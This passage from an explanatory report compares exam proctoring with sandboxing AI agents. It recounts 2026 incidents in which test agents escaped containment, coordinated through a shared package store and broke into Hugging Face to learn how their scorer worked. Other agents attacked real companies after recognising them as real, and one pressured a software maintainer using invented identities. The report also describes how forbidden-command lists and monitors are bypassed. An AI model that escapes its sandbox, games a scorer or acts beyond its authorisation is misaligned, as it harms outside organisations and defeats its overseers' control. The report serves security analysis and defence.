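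Two of the exam vendors' mistakes do apply to agent sandboxes. One is trusting evidence that the watched party can alter. A tester makes this mistake by keeping the activity log in a folder the agent can edit inside the sandbox, or by having the grader read a results file that the agent can edit. Although the tester owns the whole machine, that evidence is no more secure than an exam vendor's evidence on a student's laptop. An agent's own summary of its work is weaker still, because it relies on the agent's word. AISI's Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, avoids part of the problem because it can keep a record that the agent has no ordinary way to change.

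The other mistake is listing what is forbidden instead of what is allowed. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had posted publicly. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on which kinds of bypass the researchers counted. Anybody can post such a list, so a careful laboratory would probably do better than these figures suggest. But a complete list is hard for anyone to write, because there are usually many ways to word a command with the same effect.

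A list of allowed things is safer but not sufficient. The law school suites' lists of permitted programs failed too, because the software relied on the student's computer to identify them. An allowed list works best when the identification also happens where the party being watched can't tamper with it, as with Docker's proxy, which runs on the host.

| Control | What it relies on | Who can alter this in a home exam | Who can alter this in an agent test |
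|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The watcher being outside it | The student, who can put the exam software inside | The tester, who puts the agent inside |
| Camera and microphone check | What the computer reports about its devices | The student | No close match |
| Forbidden list | The name of a program or the wording of a command | The student | The agent, which words its own commands |
| Network limits | A rule about which connections may pass | The student, if the rule is on the laptop | Only the tester, if the rule is outside the sandbox |
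| Activity log | A complete record of what happened | The student, if the log is on the laptop | The agent, if the log is inside the sandbox; only the tester, if it is outside |

The "only the tester" entries depend on the agent staying inside its sandbox. An agent that got out with enough access to the host might also be able to change the network rule and the log. That is a reason to keep important logs on another machine, much as an exam body is better off keeping data on its own server than on the candidate's laptop.

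### A coding agent on the user's own computer

A laboratory can give an agent a machine with nothing else on it. But a coding agent at work often runs on the user's own computer, which brings back some of the exam vendor's problems. Trusted programs outside the sandbox may later act on what the agent wrote inside it, according to Pillar Security research reported in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026).

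A stronger sandbox doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's work has to leave the sandbox to be useful. In a laboratory, the tester can read the score and delete the machine, and no other program needs to open the files. But a developer opens the files in an editor and processes them with other tools, and colleagues may download them. Each of these programs treats a file in the project folder as the developer's own work. The sandbox can limit what the agent does while it is running, but it has little control over what happens to the files later.

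An agent can also do more damage on a personal computer than on a test machine. A tester can leave anything valuable off a test machine, but a personal computer may hold years of documents, saved passwords and accounts that are already signed in. Rashidi's review mentions a measurement in which agents took unrequested actions, without harmful intent, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. An unrequested clean-up of old files does no harm on a disposable machine, but on a family laptop it could delete the only copy of something.

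Strangers can also gain access, because developers often download other people's projects and ask an agent to work on them, and the agent may then read instructions that an attacker has planted there. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that allowed a downloaded project to cause harm before the user had decided whether to trust it. At a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin, contestants had to attack coding agents through ordinary use, such as with a web page or file they controlled. They demonstrated flaws in all three target agents. A working developer can seldom choose every file in the environment, as a tester can when the test doesn't need the internet.

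The user then has to set the limits, usually while trying to get something else done. One study in Rashidi's review, covering 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems, found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and approving its actions again and again. Repeated approval is also risky, because people who see too many requests may stop reading them. On a personal computer, a user may set the rules by clicking "allow" to get back to work. Rashidi notes that the protective systems in the review assume the person setting the rules is honest, and that none of them deals with mistakes in the rules.

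The user's computer is easier to protect than the student's in one important way. A student who cheats owns the machine and is trying to defeat the proctoring software on it, while the user of a coding agent normally wants the sandbox to work. A vendor can therefore ask the user to turn on the operating system's own protections, keep valuable files elsewhere or install a virtual machine, and can expect some cooperation.

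The closest equivalent to a test centre is to move the work off the user's machine, as Anthropic does for code that Claude runs in its chat product. The agent then cannot access the user's other files, but the user has to upload whatever the agent needs and will still open the results on their own machine.

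## Help from outside the monitored computer

Even if no forbidden program could run on the student's laptop and every check of the laptop gave a true result, the student could still photograph the screen with a phone, listen to a friend through an earpiece, or let somebody else sit down at the keyboard. The laptop receives the same keystrokes whether the student worked out an answer or copied it from a second screen. To catch this kind of help, an exam body has to watch the room or look for signs of it in the answers afterwards.

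Remote proctors watch the room as well as the computer. FindLaw, a legal information site, lists LSAC's rules for the online LSAT. Candidates needed a private, enclosed room and an external camera, had to scan the whole room, and could not look away from the screen for long. A live proctor watched them throughout. Companies sold help with the test anyway. Exam bodies have more control in an exam hall, but students have brought outside help into halls too.

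### Phones and photographed questions

Phones and similar devices are the most common reason for penalising students in England's main school exams. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* reports 5,025 cases of student malpractice in summer 2025, of which 2,225 (44.3%) involved phones or other communication devices. There were 17.5 million exam entries, so recorded cases are rare, but the count leaves out students who weren't caught. Students can also be penalised just for bringing a phone into the exam hall, so the figures don't show how many used one or how many sent a question to a chatbot.

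In some reported cases, the photographs were meant for people. In 2024, Japanese authorities referred a teenager to prosecutors for allegedly photographing university entrance exam questions with camera glasses and sharing them with outsiders. *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* (Jha, 2026) describes a University of Sydney investigation into allegations that someone recorded exam content with miniature cameras and distributed it online.

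A chatbot makes such a photograph more useful. A human helper has to know the subject, be free at the right hour and keep quiet afterwards, while a chatbot is always available and costs little. In a controlled test in 2025, engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used AI glasses to generate answers to an undergraduate exam. The answers scored 92.5%, which would have put the glasses in the top five of more than 100 students. The score is strong evidence of the quality of the help, but it doesn't show whether an invigilator would have noticed it.

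### Wearables in the exam hall

In September 2026, news came out that the University of Auckland in New Zealand had penalised a student for wearing smart glasses in a test. According to fijivillage's *Uni student penalised after being caught wearing smart glasses in test*, which carried Radio New Zealand's report, the organisers had announced beforehand that smart glasses and watches were forbidden. An invigilator noticed the glasses, and staff removed them and let the student finish. The university would not disclose the penalty it later imposed.

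An attentive invigilator can evidently spot some smart glasses, but Thomas Corbin, who researches assessment at Deakin University in Australia, doubts that this happens reliably. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), Corbin says most known cases are "just happenstance", because somebody happened to look or a classmate reported the student. Nobody can count the cases that invigilators missed, but some of the known ones look like luck. For example, staff at a Taiwanese medical school's entrance exam identified one pair because the frame was giving off heat.

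Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026) summarises a more general argument by Corbin and two colleagues that keeping AI out of a room works only if using it leaves some trace. A student has to take out a phone and look at it, but AI glasses can put an answer in the student's line of sight. If invigilators also can't tell these glasses from ordinary ones, they have nothing to notice.

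Corbin conceded in the same article that wearable AI was not yet widespread or very capable. Exam boards probably can't rely on either limit for long. One model of smart glasses sold seven million pairs in 2025, and the Hong Kong result suggests that the glasses themselves don't need to be very capable if they can send the question to a capable model.

Exam authorities have started to respond. South China Agricultural University disciplined several students in the summer of 2026 for taking smart glasses and other devices into final exams. Students there described stricter checks, especially of black-framed glasses (Global Times, *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams*, 2026). In England, Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, had said the regulator must "move really fast" on smart devices (Kenney, *Ofqual must move ‘really fast’ on smart tech cheating, says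 chief regulator*, 2026).

On 18 November 2026, Bauckham wrote to the exam boards. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) tells them to make sure that relevant staff, including invigilators where appropriate, can identify and respond to the misuse of wearables. Ofqual expects staff to be trained in time for the summer 2027 exams. Bauckham added that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone" and asked the boards to report before the end of November on what else they were doing.

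Training should help invigilators recognise some devices, but new models keep arriving. Some devices are also hard to take away from students. Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026) includes hearing aids among the AI-enabled devices, and a student may need prescription smart glasses to read the exam paper. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at Auckland, suggests covering the cameras on such glasses with tape. He thinks universities can cope until the same technology fits into a contact lens. Corbin thinks they have already lost, and that the burden of searching students' bodies and judging what they wear would outweigh the value of exams.

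Corbin may be right about the long run, but for now an exam hall makes cheating harder. A student at home can prepare the room and put a helper just out of the camera's view, while a student in a hall has to carry the help in and use it a few metres from an invigilator.

### Stand-ins and organised services

A stand-in who knows the material needs no hidden device. People often try this in Britain's driving tests, even though staff compare faces with photo ID. The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike* gives official figures of 2,844 recorded cases of cheating in the year to September 2025. Stand-ins accounted for 1,731 of them, or 61%, mostly in theory tests. The other 1,113 involved technology such as hidden earpieces, although staff may ask theory candidates to show their pockets are empty and may check them with a metal detector.

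The total was up 47% on the year before, but that year's total was relatively low, and the rise over two years was 21%. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the tests, attributes the increase to better detection as well as more cheating. A court heard that a stand-in could earn up to £2,000 for passing a test, and one man went to prison for eight months after impersonating learners 12 times.

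Larger cheating operations have targeted the LSAT, the law school admission test. On 18 August 2025, LSAC announced that it would suspend online LSAT testing in mainland China after the October test. In *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Krinsky blamed individuals and companies there for promoting misconduct increasingly aggressively, and wrote that such businesses claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardised test. LSAC had no in-person test in mainland China, so the suspension meant that honest candidates could no longer take the LSAT there either.

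Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that the services charged up to $8,000, and sometimes more, for a nearly perfect score. They hired groups of people to sit tests and memorise the questions, which they then compiled and sold. They also photographed exams with hidden cameras, online and in person. An executive at the test security firm Caveon described a third method, in which a service remotely takes control of the candidate's computer and answers the questions.

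It is unclear how much of this went on. On the day of the announcement, Killoran and Spivey (2025) wrote in *Statement from Dave Killoran of PowerScore and Mike Spivey* that the scope was "completely unknown" and could well be small. Both run businesses that advise law school applicants, and both had pressed LSAC to act. An LSAC spokesperson told them that the problem was more common in China but that LSAC was "absolutely aware" of it elsewhere.

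LSAC's later move to test centres works better against some of these methods than others. A service can't easily take over a computer that the centre supplies, and a stand-in has to pass an in-person ID check. But a hired candidate can memorise questions in a test centre as well as at home. A customer who buys those questions needs no device or accomplice during the exam, so a proctor has nothing to find. Fresh questions are a better defence, and LSAC has reportedly made more use of previously unscored sections to build new tests.

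### Assistants built into browsers

Since 2025, some students have had AI assistants built into their browsers. Pangram reported that the assistants in several new browsers could navigate course websites and testing software without anyone touching the keyboard or mouse. Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but universities were also worried.

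The Modern Language Association (MLA), an American body for scholars of language and literature, issued a statement on AI agents in October 2025. In the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Matthew Kirschenbaum, who served on the task force that drafted the statement, describes a widespread sense that universities are handing their core functions to educational technology. In a passage of the statement quoted by Downes, who writes about online learning, the MLA asks that institutions have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". The MLA also warns of a course in which AI sets the assignment, an agent submits the work for the student, and AI marks it.

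These assistants run on the exam computer, so they are easier to keep out of an exam than a phone is. A working lockdown browser blocks other browsers and anything built into them. The danger is greatest in the many quizzes that students take in an ordinary browser. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* advises instructors to consider proctoring or lockdown software for tests on computers, and to return to paper for quizzes and tests in courses that meet in person. Neither measure stops a student at home from using the same assistant on a second computer.

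### The agent's second device

For an AI agent, the equivalent of an exam taker's second device, such as a phone, is any system that the agent can reach and the monitor does not cover. This is not an established definition. It includes an internal service with no internet connection if agents can leave things there and nobody looks, but it excludes an internet connection if the monitor checks everything that passes over it.

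An AI agent can get help from outside its sandbox through a service it shares with other agents, where one agent can leave a message for another to collect. Agents exchanged messages through such a service during tests in 2026. Another agent's run can also help, much like a classmate who has already solved the problem. A website the agent can reach may hold a published solution. A person can also help, often without meaning to break any rule, by doing something the agent requests but cannot do from inside its sandbox.

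A student's phone has its own connection, so using it leaves no trace on the exam computer, even if the vendor records every keystroke. An agent in a sandbox has no separate connection, so each message it sends has to cross a network, disk or service that its operator controls, and the operator could log it there.

The operator may still not notice. Suppose one agent saves a file in a shared store and another opens it an hour later. A monitor that checks each run separately may flag neither action, even though the file contains the answer to the test. The logs contain the evidence, but someone has to connect the two actions.

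The operator can also monitor only its own systems. It can record what an agent sends to an outside website, but usually not what the website's owner or other visitors do with it. A person who carries out an agent's request is even more like the student's phone, because the request is recorded but the person may act on it using a computer that the operator doesn't monitor.

Like a person who memorised exam questions in advance, a model may have learned a test's answers before the test began, if they were online when its developer collected training data. No message crosses the sandbox boundary during the run, so even a complete log would not show this. As with the LSAT, the tester needs new questions.

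### What the operator should cover

An operator should start by listing everything the agent can reach, including services that seem unimportant. For each one, the operator needs to know whether an agent can send or leave anything there, and whether the monitor checks what passes through. The operator should close any unchecked route or extend the monitor to it. Giving each run its own copy of a service would stop agents from using it to pass answers to one another, but would cost more. Where runs share a service, each log entry needs to record the time and the run, so that the monitor can match each message to whoever received it.

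A tester can monitor an AI agent more thoroughly than an exam board can monitor a candidate, without doing much harm. To cover a home exam completely, the board would have to search candidates and control every phone within reach, which few people would accept. Logging everything in an agent test mostly takes storage and computing time. Such logging is harder to justify in deployment, because an agent's messages may contain a user's private documents, and the operator has to decide how much of them to keep and who may read them.

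Human help needs a separate rule. A tester can often run the test without any. Where staff have to be involved, they should record what they do for the agent and refuse to do anything for it that the sandbox was set up to prevent.

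## Agents that reached the internet during tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and AISI had reported that agents in their tests had also acted against real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get online. The agents in Anthropic's tests used a connection left open by accident, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

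### How OpenAI's agents got out

The agents first got online in May, during training, about six weeks before the test that led to the break-in. They did so through OpenAI's internal store of software packages, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages. OpenAI traces this to 8 May, when an agent without internet access received a task that depended on files stored online. The agent tried and failed to make the store fetch them, but the attempt left a file in the store.

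Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could use the store without breaking anything.

On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw that made the store send requests to the internet for them, relying partly on what other agents had written on the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated run with restricted web access used login details exposed on the public web to set up a relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting that episode to the July break-in.

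In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the store. Their heavy use made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access and rebuilt the store. Rebuilding it also erased the messages. The managers handling the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

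The agents were back on the internet the next day, having found another flaw in the rebuilt store and another way to leave messages there. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the store instead.

Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material from ExploitGym. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network.

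The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run their own commands on one of its servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers, collected credentials for other company services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

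An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, did a smaller share.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish using an unknown model. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

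On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that day. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

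OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 26 August it published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

The two companies' accounts mostly agree, but they give different impressions of who caught the agents. OpenAI's July announcement says that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but on its own the sentence might suggest that OpenAI caught the agents while they were still active. Hugging Face had cut them off on 13 July, six days before the alert, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two events.

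The accounts also cover different periods. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The investigators matched logs they had recovered from the agents' outside base with Hugging Face's own logs. They couldn't see what had happened inside OpenAI since May.

Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent connections to ExploitGym or a similar test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that this counts only customer content, and that Hugging Face also reported access to an internal database, credentials and source code. Among the corrections by the companies that Dubach tracks, Hugging Face first described the datasets more firmly as answer keys, then changed its wording to say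 that they appeared to be connected to the test.

### What the agents were after

Both companies at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, but an independent investigation found that this was only part of it. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. They studied about 1,300 complete records of runs, including the agents' chains of thought.

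In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board.

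Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. They therefore tried to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key.

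OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents were guarding against, so their break-in at another company did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's August summary describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because they were thinking about the scorer. In the terms of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agents attempted both solution contamination and grader gaming. Even if a tester had removed every copy of the answers from the internet, agents would still have looked for the scoring code.

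The investigators had better evidence of the agents' motives than Hugging Face had, because they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier trouble in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

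### Tests in which the internet was already open

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have got online. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

In all of these cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's system and find a flag, and the instructions did not limit where it could look.

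Four of the six runs were part of one incident. The fictional company shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it broke into the real company. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and continued.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software collection. The package stayed up for about an hour, and fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

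The agents got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, which required no escape and little skill. But the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had not looked.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. It partly withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection allowed Mythos 5 to reach a real company, but it doesn't explain why the model continued its attack.

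The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. That brought the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found them while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

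The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access during a cybersecurity exercise, to make the test realistic and to let them download tools. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it credits human vigilance for narrowly preventing harm in some cases, since no technical barrier would have reliably stopped the agent. The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, but they had less reason to because they already had internet access.

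Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The numbers are small and the runs were not entirely separate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of model mattered as well as the open connection.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cites a report by The Verge that a wider industry review also found similar episodes with models from Meta, though these may have differed in severity and mechanism. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions. That count covers much more than internet access.

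### What a rare event means over many runs

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even a risk that small matters because developers run tests in bulk. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments in July. A developer might reasonably ignore the risk if it planned to run a test only once.

Suppose that a developer plans 50,000 runs, that each has the same chance of an incident as the runs in Anthropic's July review, and that no run affects any other. Each run then has a chance of 1 − 6/141,006 of passing without an incident. To find the chance that all 50,000 do, multiply that number by itself 50,000 times, which gives about 0.12. The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

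1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^50,000 ≈ 0.88

So an event that almost never happens in a single run has an 88% chance of happening at least once in the batch, and the developer should expect it to happen about twice.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that the runs are independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same test, and in all four the agent attacked the same company because of the same coincidence of names, so they are closer to one chance event than to four. If they count as one, the rate falls to three in 141,006 and the answer to about 65%.

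Even that treats the remaining incidents as separate accidents, although the faulty environments all came from one supplier. Incidents that share a cause come in clusters. In ten batches of 50,000 runs, for example, nine might be properly sealed and produce no incidents, while the tenth has an open connection and produces 21. The average is still about two incidents per batch. But a developer starting one of these batches at random has a 10% chance of seeing any incidents, compared with 88% if incidents were independent, and would see 21 of them in the unsealed batch.

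Agents can also make one another's runs more dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, an agent that found a way out could tell hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store, and used them to regain administrator access. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Exam cheats benefit in a similar way when one programmer sells a bypass to a whole year of students.

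Six is also a minimum, because it counts only the runs Anthropic had found by July. The seventh run can't simply be added to the same calculation, since it came from records outside the original 141,006. The next 50,000 runs will also use different models, in environments that Anthropic has since tightened. The 88% estimate is a good reason not to ignore small risks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular developer.

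If most of the risk comes from a mistake that all the runs share, one check before the batch starts can protect thousands of runs. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal its problem. If each run instead carried its own small risk, a tester could reduce the total only by making every run safer or doing fewer of them.

### What OpenAI changed

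OpenAI's repair in early July closed the route that agents had used to gain administrator access and restricted what they could request from the package store, but kept the store and its internet connection. This narrow repair would have made sense if the problem had been one flaw in one program, but agents found another flaw in about two days.

From 20 July, OpenAI cut off whole categories of access. It stopped ExploitGym, moved agents' work in the research environment into small virtual machines, and at first blocked all outbound connections. It also blocked the package store and later removed it from the research environment. Staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

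Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI also paused aspects of its AI development, the first time it had done so over safety concerns. The company said the new controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own rules. One large training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

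The lasting changes to containment start from the assumption that agents will sometimes take over a program or a machine:

- **Outbound access:** research systems may contact only a short list of approved destinations. High-risk runs may not reach the internet even indirectly, through another service, and can get web content only from a controlled cache.
- **Isolation:** high-risk code has to run in a virtual machine. One set of network controls applies at the sandbox and another, independent set applies to the surrounding cluster.
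- **Supporting services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that agents can still reach.
- **Control of the boundary:** technical controls are meant to stop a run, or a service that agents have taken over, from changing its own network limits.
- **Testing:** OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environment regularly and look for gaps.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. It expects the new controls together to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20% on average.

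The rule against indirect access most directly addresses what went wrong in July. The agents had no internet connection of their own, as the rule at the time required, but they got out through the store next to them, which had a connection and would act on their requests. Two independent layers of network control should also help, as long as they don't share a flaw or an administrator password.

A virtual machine alone would probably have made less difference. On 9 July, agents had already taken control of the virtual machine around their sandbox but still needed the store to get online. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the whole arrangement works. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, so their independence gives no extra reason to believe OpenAI's claims about those fixes.

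### Configuration errors or capable agents

Some security specialists see these incidents as a familiar problem. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that the outcome still depends on long-established security fundamentals. He makes the same argument about Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

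Others think the agents have changed the problem. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in software containers, says, "Everything that can be exploited will be exploited." Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

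One way to compare these views is to ask what a careful check could have found before each test began.

| Tester | How agents got online | What a check beforehand could have found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in an approved package store | That all the agents shared a store with internet access, but not the unknown flaws in it |
| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | That the test machines could reach the internet |
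| AISI | Access given on purpose | No fault in the connection, only a decision to reconsider |

The configuration view fits Anthropic's case best, because somebody could have discovered the internet connection by trying to load a web page from the test machine. The view fits OpenAI's case only partly. One weakness was that thousands of agents shared one login to one connected service, which someone might have questioned in an ordinary review. But the agents also used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so no checklist would have included them.

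The strongest evidence for the other view is what happened between 5 and 8 July. OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the store, so it blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service, but it lost control of the service again within days. Its staff took that flaw seriously but wrongly thought that fixing it would be enough.

Still, some of the controls worked. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agent that tried to connect directly, and Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, according to Dubach. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests never joined the message board. In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unauthorised action, even with the internet open. Because only one agent has to find a gap, thousands of persistent agents that can share discoveries have a much better chance than a single agent, which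 may well miss it.

The two explanations also overlap more than they seem to, since the same sandbox configuration can be adequate for one model and unsafe for a stronger one. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. OpenAI's president, Brockman, came to a similar conclusion about his company, writing in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

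A tester therefore needs to check the sandbox again for each new model, and ideally to have that model attack it under supervision before the real test. OpenAI's plan for regular automated attacks would do part of this. However, failed attacks are limited evidence that a sandbox is secure, because a few hundred supervised attempts may miss a gap that one agent in 50,000 would find.

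## Whether monitoring catches cheating

PSI's incident rates and LSAC's score holds don't count anyone who cheated unnoticed. To measure how much cheating a monitor misses, evaluators need to know in advance which test takers are cheating, and the simplest way is to ask some of them to cheat.

### A trial with known cheats

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021) describes a trial that Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues ran at the University of Twente in the Netherlands during the pandemic. Thirty computer science students sat a mock exam on a first-year course they had already taken. The researchers asked six of them to cheat any way they could, and encouraged technical methods. They asked five others to act nervously but answer honestly. The remaining 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

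Proctorio records each student and calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100, using measures such as noise, head and eye movement, and copying and pasting. It flagged none of the six cheats. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings and caught one, a student whom the software had locked out several times. Some of the cheats had run the exam inside virtual machines, which neither the software nor the reviewers noticed. Burgess and colleagues found the same weakness in all four law school suites. Other cheats got help by voice call or phone.

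The software did not flag any of the 24 honest students either, even the nervous ones, while a reviewer wrongly suspected one. But this is little evidence that the software can tell honest students from cheaters, because it flagged nobody.

Bergmans and colleagues also checked whether better settings would have helped. Eindhoven University of Technology had recommended that staff always review the 20% of recordings with the highest suspicion levels. On the default settings, that group would have included only one of the six cheaters. Giving more weight to sound or typing added two more, but the human reviewers had cleared both. The researchers then tried to design settings to expose each cheater individually, knowing who had cheated and how. Three of the six still stayed out of the top 20%. The software had not collected the evidence needed to catch those three, so no change of threshold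 would have helped.

### What the reviewers could see

The reviewers had trouble for ordinary reasons. A laptop camera shows nothing below the chest, so a student can look at a phone or notes without much risk. Many students scanned their rooms too quickly or left out the desk. Some ID photos were too unclear for the reviewers to recognise anyone.

Watching a whole recording was also so boring that every reviewer switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted. Under the review plan, reviewers were already supposed to watch a full recording only if the software gave it a suspicion level above 30, and to make a spot check if the level was 20 or lower. A cheat with a low suspicion level therefore got little human attention. In Dalrymple's layered approach, human proctors are supposed to correct the software's mistakes, but they can't correct many if the software's ratings and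 highlights determine where they look.

### How much six cheats can prove

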